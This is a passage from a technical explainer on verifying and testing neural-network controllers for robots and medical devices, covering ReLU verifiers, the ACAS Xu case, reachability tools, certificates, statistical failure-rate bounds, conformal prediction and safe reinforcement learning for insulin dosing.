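1000·ReLU(*x* − 1.203) − 2000·ReLU(*x* − 1.204) + 1000·ReLU(*x* − 1.205),

which is zero except between 1.203 and 1.205 metres. In that two-millimetre gap the commanded speed shoots up to 2 metres per second and drops back, and all 201 tests still pass. Extra inputs make the problem much worse. Trying 100 values for each of five inputs takes ten billion tests, and there are still gaps between them.

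### ACAS Xu

The founding case for this kind of proof was ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tells an aircraft whether to turn when another one, the intruder, comes near. Its developers had stored the advice in a 2-gigabyte table, and a prototype replaced the table with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes as input the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn.

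In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of these networks. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the researchers argued that this was not enough because wrong advice could still occur between the simulated cases.

The difficulty comes from the ReLU units, each of which is either on (passing its input through) or off (giving zero). For any fixed combination of on and off units, the network reduces to a linear formula, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can check quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, a number with 91 digits.

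Katz and colleagues also argued that no shortcut is likely to work in every case, because the problem is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds them quickly, and a fast method for one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them.

Their argument turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle of this kind asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression

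1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − (1 − C))

equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. A network can compute this for every clause and add up the results. With 50 clauses, the output reaches 50 only if some choice of values satisfies them all. A verifier that can tell whether the output always stays below 50 has therefore solved the puzzle.

*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplied a bound that earlier arguments lacked. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proved that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with a single layer.

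NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical cases are easier. The Reluplex program extends the simplex method by allowing violations of the ReLU rules at first and repairing them one by one. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a unit only when that unit has needed repair five times. After splits on about a tenth of the units, the bounds were often enough to determine whether each of the others was on or off.

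Reluplex proved two properties for each of 42 networks in a total of about 11 hours. Under both properties, the network never reports "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead. Reluplex proved another property, about distant and slow intruders, for 41 networks in an average of 2.7 hours each, and ran out of time on four more. It also found a fault in one network. When the two aircraft were far apart in height, that network was supposed either to repeat its "weak left" advice or to report "clear of conflict", but Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. There had already been signs of this error in simulations, and the plan was to remove it by retraining.

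The researchers expected that "clear of conflict" would never get the worst score when the intruder was far away and slow, but 35 of 36 networks broke this rule. Because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, the researchers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable, which means the error was in the formula expressing the rule.

### Bounds and splits

Most verifiers now work with bounds. The simplest kind tracks the range of each number through the network. In the speed controller, *x* lies between 0 and 2, so the first unit's output does too. The second unit's input lies between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the two ranges gives a speed between −1 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove "at most 1.5". Its upper limit combines two outputs that can't occur together, since the first unit outputs 2 only when *x* = 2 and the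 second outputs 0 only when *x* is 1 or less.

Splitting the region at *x* = 1, where the second unit switches on, solves the problem. Below 1 the second unit is off, so the speed is *x*, which is at most 1. Above 1 both units are on, so the speed is *x* − (*x* − 1), which is 1. The controller therefore never commands more than 1 metre per second.

The split works only because the calculation keeps *x* in the formula. Plain ranges on the upper half would give 1 to 2 for the first unit and 0 to 1 for the second, and a speed of up to 2 again. Linear bound propagation avoids this by tracking straight-line formulas in *x* instead of ranges. Where a unit might be on or off, it replaces the unit's bent graph with a straight line above it and another below it. For the second unit, the line α(*x* − 1) lies on or below the true output for any slope α between 0 and 1. The speed is then at most

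*x* − α(*x* − 1),

which is largest at *x* = 2, where it equals 2 − α. A slope of 0 gives the useless bound of 2. A slope of 1 gives a bound of 1 and proves the property without any split.

In a large network, even the best slopes leave some error in the bounds at many units, and it adds up. The verifier then uses branch-and-bound. It computes bounds for the whole region and stops if they prove the property or a search finds a counterexample. Otherwise, it divides the region in two, or treats a unit's on and off states as separate cases, and tries again on each part, where the lines fit more closely. For a ReLU network, this must eventually prove the property or find a counterexample, because the network is linear once every unit's state is fixed, but the number of parts can double with each round of splitting.

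The best-known program of this type is α,β-CROWN, where α stands for the adjustable slopes and β for the numbers that account for the splits in the bounds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor.

### Results from the 2026 competition

An annual competition tests verifiers on shared problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The ACAS Xu problems, some of which Reluplex had failed to solve, have become routine. Three tools settled all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per problem, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

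The main part of the competition had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. Second place went to Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It settled 3,108 and gave no wrong answers.

The high scores partly reflect which problems people submit. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million weights, while a vision-language-action model can have billions. Many of the other networks are cut-down versions of those in real use. The two vision transformers, a type of network now common in robotics, have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of their small test images correctly. The object detector has a much smaller core than the original. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 image-classifier problems chosen to include very hard cases.

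Verifiers can also be wrong. One new tool gave 955 incorrect or unsupported answers, which its developer partly blames on a last-minute bug, and the tool in fourth place gave 94. To catch such errors, the competition includes 100 networks built from logic puzzles with known answers. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is harder to check. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to write out its proofs so that a separate program can check them.

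Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a robot's computer rounds every result, and different chips and software libraries round differently. If the proven maximum is extremely close to the limit, the running network could slightly exceed the limit. Engineers can reduce this risk by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need.

### From one decision to a closed loop

A proof that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is ahead covers a single decision. Avoiding a collision depends on many decisions in a row and on how the aircraft moves between them. Katz and colleagues left the question of whether the aircraft avoids a collision to later work.

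A tool can check whether the system could enter a forbidden state within a given period by computing reachable sets. It starts with the set of all possible starting states, bounds the actions the policy could choose from them, and computes a set that contains every possible next state. It repeats this for each time step. If none of the sets contains a forbidden state, the system is safe for that period. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the computed set is larger than the true one and the system may never reach the forbidden states in it.

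The excess can grow quickly. Suppose the corridor robot starts up to 10 centimetres to either side of the centre line, and in each cycle its policy steers it back by half the current offset. After ten cycles the robot is always within about a tenth of a millimetre of the line. A tool that bounds the policy and the motion separately calculates that the offset is up to 10 centimetres either way and the correction up to 5, so the new offset could be up to 15. This pairs a robot on the far left with the correction meant for one on the far right. The calculated range grows by half in every cycle, and after ten cycles it extends 5.8 metres to either side of the line.

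Carrying the offset through the calculation as a formula removes this error, because subtracting half the offset from the whole offset always leaves half. With a real network the formulas are only approximate, so each step still adds some slack, which later steps carry forward. A tool that stores every set as an upright box also adds slack, because a square turned by 45 degrees needs a box with twice its area. Ten such turns, with the result boxed again each time, multiply the area by about a thousand.

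*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a tool designed to limit both kinds of error. It encloses the equations of motion between linear bounds, the same form that network verifiers use for ReLU units. This lets it chain the network and the motion together over all time steps and pass bounds through the whole chain. By default it stores a box (a range for each state variable) at each step, which is fast. If that fails, it traces the bounds back to the starting state as formulas. It can also split the range of a state variable partway through the run, whereas ordinary network verifiers can split only the starting region.

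The researchers tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 round of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that verify control systems. In four, the required property is false, so the tools could only compute the sets. The table lists the other eight, with times for CLIPPER and CORA, the strongest of the five existing tools in the comparison.

| System | State variables | Policy network | Period covered | CLIPPER | CORA |
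|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 units | 5 s | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Cart with a rotating actuator | 4 | 3 layers of 100 | 20 s | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Simple car model | 4 | 1 layer of 500 | 10 s | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 layers of 64 | 3 s | 3.5 s | inconclusive |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
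| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | inconclusive | inconclusive |

CLIPPER certified six of the eight systems, and no other tool certified either of the remaining two. CORA was faster on the car and the navigation robot, probably because its sets can rotate and CLIPPER's boxes cannot.

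These networks have at most a few hundred units, and their inputs are a handful of measured numbers, not camera images. Akinwande and colleagues state that current solvers do not yet handle the network sizes and complicated motion found in autonomous systems. The proofs cover only 3 to 20 seconds of operation. They also apply to a model of each system that advances in discrete time steps, so they do not rule out a violation between steps.

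The motion can be harder to bound than the network. In the car problem, only seven of the 500 units could be either on or off in the first pass, and CLIPPER did not need to split a unit in any of the 12 problems.

### Training a network that is easier to verify

The two navigation problems use the same robot and networks of the same size, but one network had extra training to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. CLIPPER verified that network about eight times faster than the other, and CORA about 36 times faster. Training therefore affects how easy a network is to verify. Some researchers train the policy together with a certificate, a function that makes the proof short.

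One kind of certificate is a Lyapunov function. It gives each state a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and the number must fall with every step. The square of the offset works for the steering example, because each step halves the offset and so divides its square by four. The robot therefore always approaches the centre line. The same calculation applies to every future step, so nobody needs to follow the robot through ten cycles. A barrier function, introduced in the previous section, similarly shows that a system never leaves its safe set.

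For a complicated system, the certificate can itself be a neural network. Li and colleagues explain that the policy, the motion model and the certificate then form one large function, and the verifier only has to check that this function's output has the right sign throughout a region. Training can alternate with checking. When the verifier finds a state where the condition fails, the engineers add it to the training data and continue training. The certificate's value cannot fall any further at the target, so the check allows a small tolerance there. The engineers must also show that the system cannot leave the region they checked.

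The 2026 competition included 80 problems of this type for a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The two leading tools settled all of them, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. But the motion model was also a small neural network, trained to approximate the quadrotor's equations, so the proofs apply to a real quadrotor only as far as that approximation is accurate.

In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) checked barrier functions in the same way. The condition involves how fast the function changes, which is harder to check than an output, so they extended linear bounds to the network's slopes. They compared their program with dReal, an older solver that works with the exact formulas. On one network with two layers of 64 units, their program took 1.7 seconds and dReal took over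 ten minutes. On a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, their program finished in under two and a half minutes, while dReal ran out of time.

The hardest of the six problems involved a network with only two layers of 64 units, but it took 36 minutes and about three million regions, so network size is a poor guide to difficulty. Regions where the condition only just holds have to be split into many small pieces, and each additional state variable tends to multiply the number of pieces.

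A verified barrier function shows that every state in the safe set has a safe action, but not that the learned policy will choose one. It is therefore most useful inside a safety filter, where only the barrier network needs a proof.

### Copying the policy into a decision tree

An older approach replaces the network with a simpler model. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method that trains a decision tree to imitate a trained network. The tree asks yes-or-no questions, such as "is the distance below 0.8 metres?", and each path through it ends in a fixed action. A tree with 500 endings has 500 cases to check, while a network with 500 ReLU units could have up to 2⁵⁰⁰.

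A decision tree trained only on recordings of the network soon makes a small mistake and reaches states that the recordings don't cover. VIPER therefore lets the tree act, looks up what the network would have done in the states it reaches, and retrains the tree on those actions. It gives more weight to states in which a wrong action would do more harm. The researchers proved that one of their trees never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced on a cart. Both performed as well as the networks they copied.

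These tasks had a few meaningful inputs, such as the position and speed of a ball. A tree that worked on camera images would have to test the brightness of single pixels, which reveals little about what is in front of the robot. The proof also applies only to the tree, so the tree has to run on the robot in place of the network. Copying rules into a network gives up the tree's advantage of being easier to verify. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, were trained to copy a table, and another network was trained to copy an insulin-dosing algorithm.

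### The specification gap

All these methods need a formula for the inputs of interest. For ACAS Xu, an engineer can write "distance above 55,000 feet". For a robot that steers by camera, the important property is "if there is a person in the image, slow down", but nobody has a formula that separates images with a person from images without one. A robot with such a formula would hardly need a learned detector. Faster verifiers do not solve this problem, called the specification gap, because they still need the formula.

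Researchers usually substitute a property that they can write down. Many competition problems start from one correctly classified photograph and allow every pixel to change slightly, often by one or two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The verifier proves that no combination of these changes alters the network's answer. The proof rules out some deliberate attacks and some sensor noise. It does not cover a photograph in which the same person stands a little further to the left, because that movement changes many pixels by much more.

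Another set of 100 problems covers camera movement in an indoor robotics dataset. The leading tools settled 99 of them, but the movements are minute, for example a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre.

Training a network to be provable against larger input changes lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers whose developers trained them specifically to be provable. A network trained for pixel changes of two steps classified 84% of images correctly, and the verifier could confirm the answer for 66%. For a network trained for changes of eight steps, the figures were 57% and 35%.

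Language has a similar gap, which matters for robots that take spoken instructions. One group of competition problems uses small networks that classify sentences, for example by whether the speaker is asking if they are talking to a robot. The researchers converted each sentence and its paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them. The verifiers found a counterexample in 662 of 1,080 boxes. Some of these counterexamples may be harmless, because a point in a box may not match any sentence a person could say.

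The alternative is to model the sensor by training an image generator that turns a distance and a few numbers describing the scene's appearance into the picture a camera would take. When engineers connect the generator to the policy, the combined network has only a few inputs, so "obstacle 20 metres ahead" can again be written as a formula.

Akinwande and colleagues applied CLIPPER to an emergency braking system of this kind. The car approaches a stopped obstacle, and its policy receives generated images 20 times a second. Earlier researchers had divided all combinations of distance and speed into 10,000 cells. After 374 hours of computing on graphics processors, they had neither found a crash nor proved safety in 3,868 cells. CLIPPER resolved 1,116 of these, which left 2,752 of the 10,000 cells unresolved.

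One of its methods can prove a cell safe without analyzing the network. The policy can never output less than zero braking, and drag slows the car even when the brakes are off. If the car would coast to a stop before reaching the obstacle, the cell is therefore safe whatever the policy does. The same kind of argument supports a rule layer.

The proofs for the other cells depend on the generator. It used four numbers to set the appearance of the scene, and the test allowed each to vary by only 0.01 in either direction. The generator may be unable to produce images like those a real camera takes with low sun, a dirty lens or an unusual vehicle in view. Engineers can test how well its images match a real camera's, but that evidence is statistical, so the overall safety claim is no stronger than those tests.

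### Proofs about the rule layer's code

A rule layer is much easier to verify because it is ordinary code whose inputs already have a meaning. The corridor robot from the first section needs *v*/10 + *v*²/2 metres to stop from a speed *v* and must stay half a metre from people. If the free distance is *d*, a programmer could calculate the highest permitted speed as

−0.1 + √(0.01 + 2(*d* − 0.5)).

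At 1.6 metres this correctly gives about 1.39 metres per second. But if somebody steps in to 0.45 metres, the code takes the square root of a negative number. In C and many other languages the result is a special value called "not a number", and any greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false. If the next line checks whether the proposed speed is greater than the limit, the result is false, and the robot moves at the proposed speed with a person right in front of it.

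A tester who tried only distances above half a metre would miss this bug. A program verifier would find it by checking whether the output is zero for every distance below half a metre, and the fix takes one line.

Proofs about larger programs can take a lot of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. This simple rule layer is far shorter, but the robot maker still has to specify the half-metre rule, the braking model and the permitted sensor error correctly.

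A proof of the code also assumes that the distance *d* is correct. If *d* comes from a learned detector of people in camera images, the specification gap reappears inside the rule layer. A laser scanner can replace the learned detector, but it measures the distance to any object, so the robot will also stop for curtains and empty trolleys.

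## Statistical tests and simulation before use

Statistical tests avoid the specification gap because engineers can count how often a robot breaks the constraint without a formula that defines "a person in the image". The strength of this evidence depends first on how many tests they run.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose the corridor robot completes *n* test deliveries and never comes within half a metre of anyone. If each delivery fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a run without failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The conventional upper limit for *p* is the value at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance:

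(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 deliveries without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. This confidence level means that a robot with a higher failure rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time. If one delivery fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

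To show a rate of at most one failure per million decisions, the robot must make 3 million decisions without a failure, which takes 83 hours at ten decisions a second. But that rate allows one failure every 28 hours of driving, which no hospital would accept. Showing that the robot fails at most once in ten years of continuous driving would take thirty years of failure-free driving, or one year with thirty robots.

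Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take that fleet about 400 years and 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires about 96 deaths.

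The software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in Jones's (2025) mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that this reasoning assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. If engineers retrain the corridor robot after 900 deliveries, those deliveries are, strictly speaking, evidence about the old policy. The trials must also be independent. Eighty-three hours in one quiet ward at night contain 3 million decisions but very few different situations.

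### Searching for failures

Engineers can save time by deliberately searching for failures. In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement learning program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise or the movements of other road users. It scores higher when the system fails, and higher still when the disturbances that caused the failure were likely. Diffusion-based failure sampling instead trains a generative model, of the type used in many image generators, to produce disturbances that lead to failure.

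*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the first use of both methods on a commercial self-driving truck system. The study found rare failures that ordinary random testing had missed, then looked for patterns of sensor noise shared by the failures, which can help engineers find the cause.

A search gives no failure rate. If the program causes 50 crashes in 1,000 simulated runs, the 5% figure reflects how hard it tried.

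### Importance sampling

Importance sampling also makes dangerous situations more common in the simulation, but then corrects for this to estimate how often the system would fail in normal use. This helps when failures are rare. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a policy for the four-legged robot Go2 that failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 simulated runs. At that rate, ordinary sampling would need about 2,800 runs to produce one failure and 280,000 to produce a hundred.

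The correction weights each run by its probability in normal use divided by its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failed runs' weights divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose somebody steps suddenly in front of the corridor robot in one delivery out of 1,000. Engineers simulate 1,000 deliveries and make this happen in half of them. They weight each of those 500 runs by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If the robot fails in 20 of those runs and in none of the other 500, the estimate is 20 × 0.002/1,000, or one failure in 25,000 deliveries. With ordinary sampling, it would take 25,000 runs on average to get one failure.

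The other 500 runs each have a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. If one of them had failed, perhaps because of a reflection from a glass door, it would have added 0.002, making the estimate about fifty times higher. If such failures exist but none occurs in the test, the estimate is much too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies rare harmful outputs of language models, calls this problem under-coverage. Under-coverage can make an estimate badly wrong even when the test produces many more failures than ordinary sampling would.

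The method works best when engineers already know roughly where the failures are. They must also know how often people step out. If they assume this happens in one delivery in 1,000 and the true figure is one in 100, the robot will fail ten times as often as they estimated.

### Learned video simulators

Conventional simulators handle cloth, cables and cluttered kitchens poorly because someone has to model every object. A learned video simulator, also called a world model, is a network trained on recordings of robots to predict what the cameras will show after a given action. The policy takes the predicted images as input and outputs its next action, and the simulator then predicts the result.

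Researchers judge these simulators by how well success rates in simulation match those on real robots. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 across three policies and four tasks. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 across six policies with 90 sessions each, but its test was easier in one respect. The simulator received the whole sequence of actions in advance, so the policies did not have to react to its images.

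Simulated success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong. If three policies succeed in 50%, 60% and 70% of real attempts and in 70%, 80% and 90% of simulated ones, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every simulated rate is 20 points too high. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, therefore finds the simulators useful mainly for ranking policies.

Simulators can overestimate or underestimate a policy. Both simulators tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were in reality, while those in *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) tended to underestimate policies until researchers trained one of them further on recordings of the robot in question. Overestimates are worse for safety. A simulator trained mostly on recordings of successful attempts may show a gripper lifting a cup that it missed in reality. *ProWorld* reduced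 this error by adding failed attempts from a conventional simulator to the training data.

*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations on four tasks, but drew the starting positions from the simulator's own training distribution. The correlations therefore do not show how accurate the simulator would be in an unfamiliar room.

These studies also measured task success, and none of their correlations shows whether a simulator can predict rare violations of a safety constraint. *PlayWorld* (2026) ran 20 real trials per policy to check its simulator. A policy that never failed in those trials could still have had a true failure rate as high as 14%. Simulating a million deliveries would make the 3/*n* limit tiny, but that limit would apply only to deliveries in the simulator.

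### Estimating a new policy from old records

When trials could harm people, researchers may have only records of what an earlier policy did. Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate how a new policy would perform, with the same weights as importance sampling.

In 1,000 invented records of patients with similar glucose levels, the old policy gave 2 units of insulin to 900 patients, of whom 27 (3%) then had low blood sugar. It gave 4 units to the other 100, of whom 12 (12%) did. A proposed policy would give each dose to half the patients, so each 4-unit record has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each 2-unit record a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The estimated rate of low blood sugar under the proposed policy is (12 × 5 + 27 × 0.56)/1,000, or about 7.5%, calculated without trying the policy on any patient.

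Now suppose the new policy would sometimes give 6 units. The old policy never did, so calculating the weight would require dividing by zero, and there is no record to apply it to. Researchers can fit a curve to the known doses, but they cannot tell from the records which curve is right. One curve that fits the records perfectly adds 9 percentage points of risk for each extra 2 units, which gives a risk of 21% at 6 units. Another fits equally well but multiplies the risk by four for each extra 2 units, which gives 48%.

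Records from more patients on the old doses would not help. The new policy may also differ from the old one in the decisions it is meant to improve, so the records can contain the least information about the most important decisions.

Long sequences make the estimate less reliable even when the old policy tried every dose. An insulin pump that adjusts its dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If the old policy chose the same dose as the new one 99% of the time, only about 5.5% of its day-long records would match the new policy throughout. The estimate would depend on those few days, each with a large weight.

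The records must also contain whatever influenced the old decisions. If doctors gave 4 units mainly to patients who were about to eat a large meal, and nobody recorded the meals, the 12% figure would understate the risk of giving 4 units to everyone else.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to calculate how far off its next prediction is likely to be. It does not require knowledge of how the model works internally.

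Suppose a model predicts the lowest glucose level a patient will reach after a dose. In nine earlier cases, it overestimated that level by 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12, 15 and 30 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). If the next case is of the same kind as these nine, its error is equally likely to have any rank, from smallest to largest, among the ten. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, and so no larger than 15 mg/dL.

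A safety filter can use this number as a margin. If glucose must stay above 70 mg/dL, the filter accepts a dose only when the model predicts a minimum of at least 85 mg/dL. For a randomly chosen case, the chance that the prediction is more than 15 mg/dL too high is at most 20%. A 99.9% bound takes at least 999 earlier cases, so conformal prediction still requires a lot of data to show that something is rare.

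The 80% is an average over cases, so the model could be right for every adult and wrong for most children. The calculation also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the cases were equally likely to come in any order. This assumption fails in a closed loop, because each state follows from the last and a new policy leads to different states. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, calculated ranges that should have contained 90% of simulated glucose readings. The ranges contained 90.8% under normal conditions, but 87.2% when virtual patients ate meals without telling the system.

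*Adaptive switching.* An adaptive version changes the margin while the system runs. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) use it in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* to decide when a robot should switch from its learned policy to a learned fallback. A network gives each proposed action a safety value, which should be positive if the action is safe. After each step, the filter compares this value with a new estimate from the next camera image and records any overestimate. It uses these overestimates to set the margin, which it adds to its switching threshold.

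The filter chooses the margin using an error allowance α(*t*), which changes after each step by the rule

α(*t* + 1) = α(*t*) + λ(α − error),

where α is the target error rate, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and "error" is 1 if the overestimate exceeded the margin and 0 if not. A smaller allowance means a larger margin. In one experiment α was 0.2 and λ was 0.05, so each error lowered the allowance by 0.04 and each correct bound raised it by 0.01. One error therefore balances four correct bounds, which keeps the long-run error rate at 20%. If errors accumulate, the margin becomes infinite and the robot switches to the fallback.

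Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It limits the average error rate over a long run, but not the size or timing of the errors. With these settings and a starting allowance of 0.2, the formula permits an error rate of up to 37% over the first 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten decisions a second. Errors are also measured against the network's own safety values, so if the network fails to recognise an obstacle in both images, the filter records no error.

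The researchers tested the method on a simulated car that used a camera to steer towards a series of goals among obstacles. The table shows averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Filter | Steps with an unsafe value | Steps under the fallback | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, 40% error target | 44.0 | 415.8 | 1.32 |
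| Adaptive, 10% error target | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

The adaptive filter was much safer than the fixed one, and both greatly reduced the car's flexibility, by similar amounts. With either filter, the car reached less than a quarter as many goals as it did without one. The study also used the learned network to label steps as unsafe, so the safety figures are not counts of collisions.

Conformal prediction can also set a deadline for recovering from a fault. In *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026), a learned controller adapts during flight when one of a simulated spacecraft's actuators develops a fault. Adapting takes time, and a filter that takes over permanently as soon as a problem appears can prevent a recovery that is already under way. A deadline lets the filter wait. For example, if engineers had timed 99 successful recoveries, they could use the 95th shortest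 time as the deadline, and a similar recovery would finish in time with 95% probability. Shojaei's version left the learned controller in control 94.5% of the time and still detected failures to recover.

That controller recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator's direction within its training range. Beyond that range, a retrained version recovered from only 57% to 67%. Training on four times as much data from the original range made the results worse, so the variety of the data mattered more than the amount.

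### Trained-in constraints on unfamiliar patients

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested whether a constraint learned on one patient still holds for others in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They compared eight algorithms for safe reinforcement learning, which maximise a reward while keeping a measure of unsafe behaviour below a limit on average. Some raise the penalty for violations until the policy meets the limit. Others, such as constrained policy optimization (CPO), restrict each update to the policy.

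The policies recommended meals and extra doses of insulin to virtual patients. Eight algorithms were each applied to every combination of treatment group (type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump, and type 2 without one) and age group (children, adolescents and adults), making 72 settings. The researchers trained each policy on a single virtual patient in one-day simulations, then tested it for seven simulated days on nine other patients whose bodies absorbed and responded to insulin differently.

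The main measure was time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The first two columns of figures below show time in range without a run-time filter. The last three show how many percentage points the researchers' filter added.

| Algorithm | Training patients (%) | Unseen patients (%) | Gain, type 1 | Gain, type 2 with pump | Gain, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
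| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |

Seven of the eight algorithms kept the training patients in range more than 80% of the time, which was one of the training targets. The eighth, PCPO, performed badly from the start. On unseen patients, none of the eight met the 80% target or the target for a risk index that penalises dangerous highs and lows. Time in range for the first seven fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, or roughly two to three hours a day.

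Kwon and colleagues trained on one patient per group because data about individual patients are scarce. This is a severe test, and a policy trained on hundreds of patients might degrade less on new ones. But the results show that, whichever of these algorithms is used, meeting a constraint in training is weak evidence that the policy will meet it for patients with a different physiology.

Kwon and colleagues call their run-time filter a shield, although it works more like the predictive filters described earlier. A learned model forecasts glucose over the next two hours for each of the policy's most likely recommendations. The model adapts to the patient by fitting a weighted mix of several learned glucose curves to recent readings. The filter penalises any recommendation predicted to take glucose below 80 mg/dL or above an upper threshold.

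The penalty only makes a risky recommendation less likely. Suppose the policy would choose a dangerous dose with 90% probability and a safe one with 10%. The filter adds its penalty to the logarithm of the probability, so a penalty of 3 divides the odds of the dangerous dose by about 20. The filtered policy would still choose it 31% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

The filter also stops forecasting when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors in that range led to repeated, unnecessary corrections. The policy acts alone in this range, even though low blood sugar officially begins at 70. Below 60, a fixed rule blocks all insulin and recommends carbohydrates.

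A theorem in the paper states that glucose will stay above 70 mg/dL with a chosen probability after any dose the filter permits. It assumes that the forecast is rarely more than 10 mg/dL too high, the kind of margin conformal prediction can supply. The theorem does not cover penalised doses that the policy chooses anyway, or decisions in the zone where forecasting stops.

Even so, the filter increased time in range in 22 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and treatment group, by up to 14 points. But in type 2 patients without pumps, three algorithms produced clearly larger glucose swings with the filter than without it. The forecasting model was also trained on the same simulator used for the test, and Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could make its forecasts wrong.

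They also tried a simpler filter with fixed thresholds, modelled on pumps that suspend insulin when glucose is low. It often did worse than no filter. It responded to high glucose with large insulin doses, which caused lows, and then recommended food, which raised glucose again. But when the policy was poor, as with PCPO, the fixed rules could do better than the forecasting filter. The forecasting filter mostly chooses among the policy's suggestions, so it can do little if they are all bad. It therefore lacks the main advantage of a Simplex design, whose safety argument holds whatever the policy proposes.

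### Fixed dose limits

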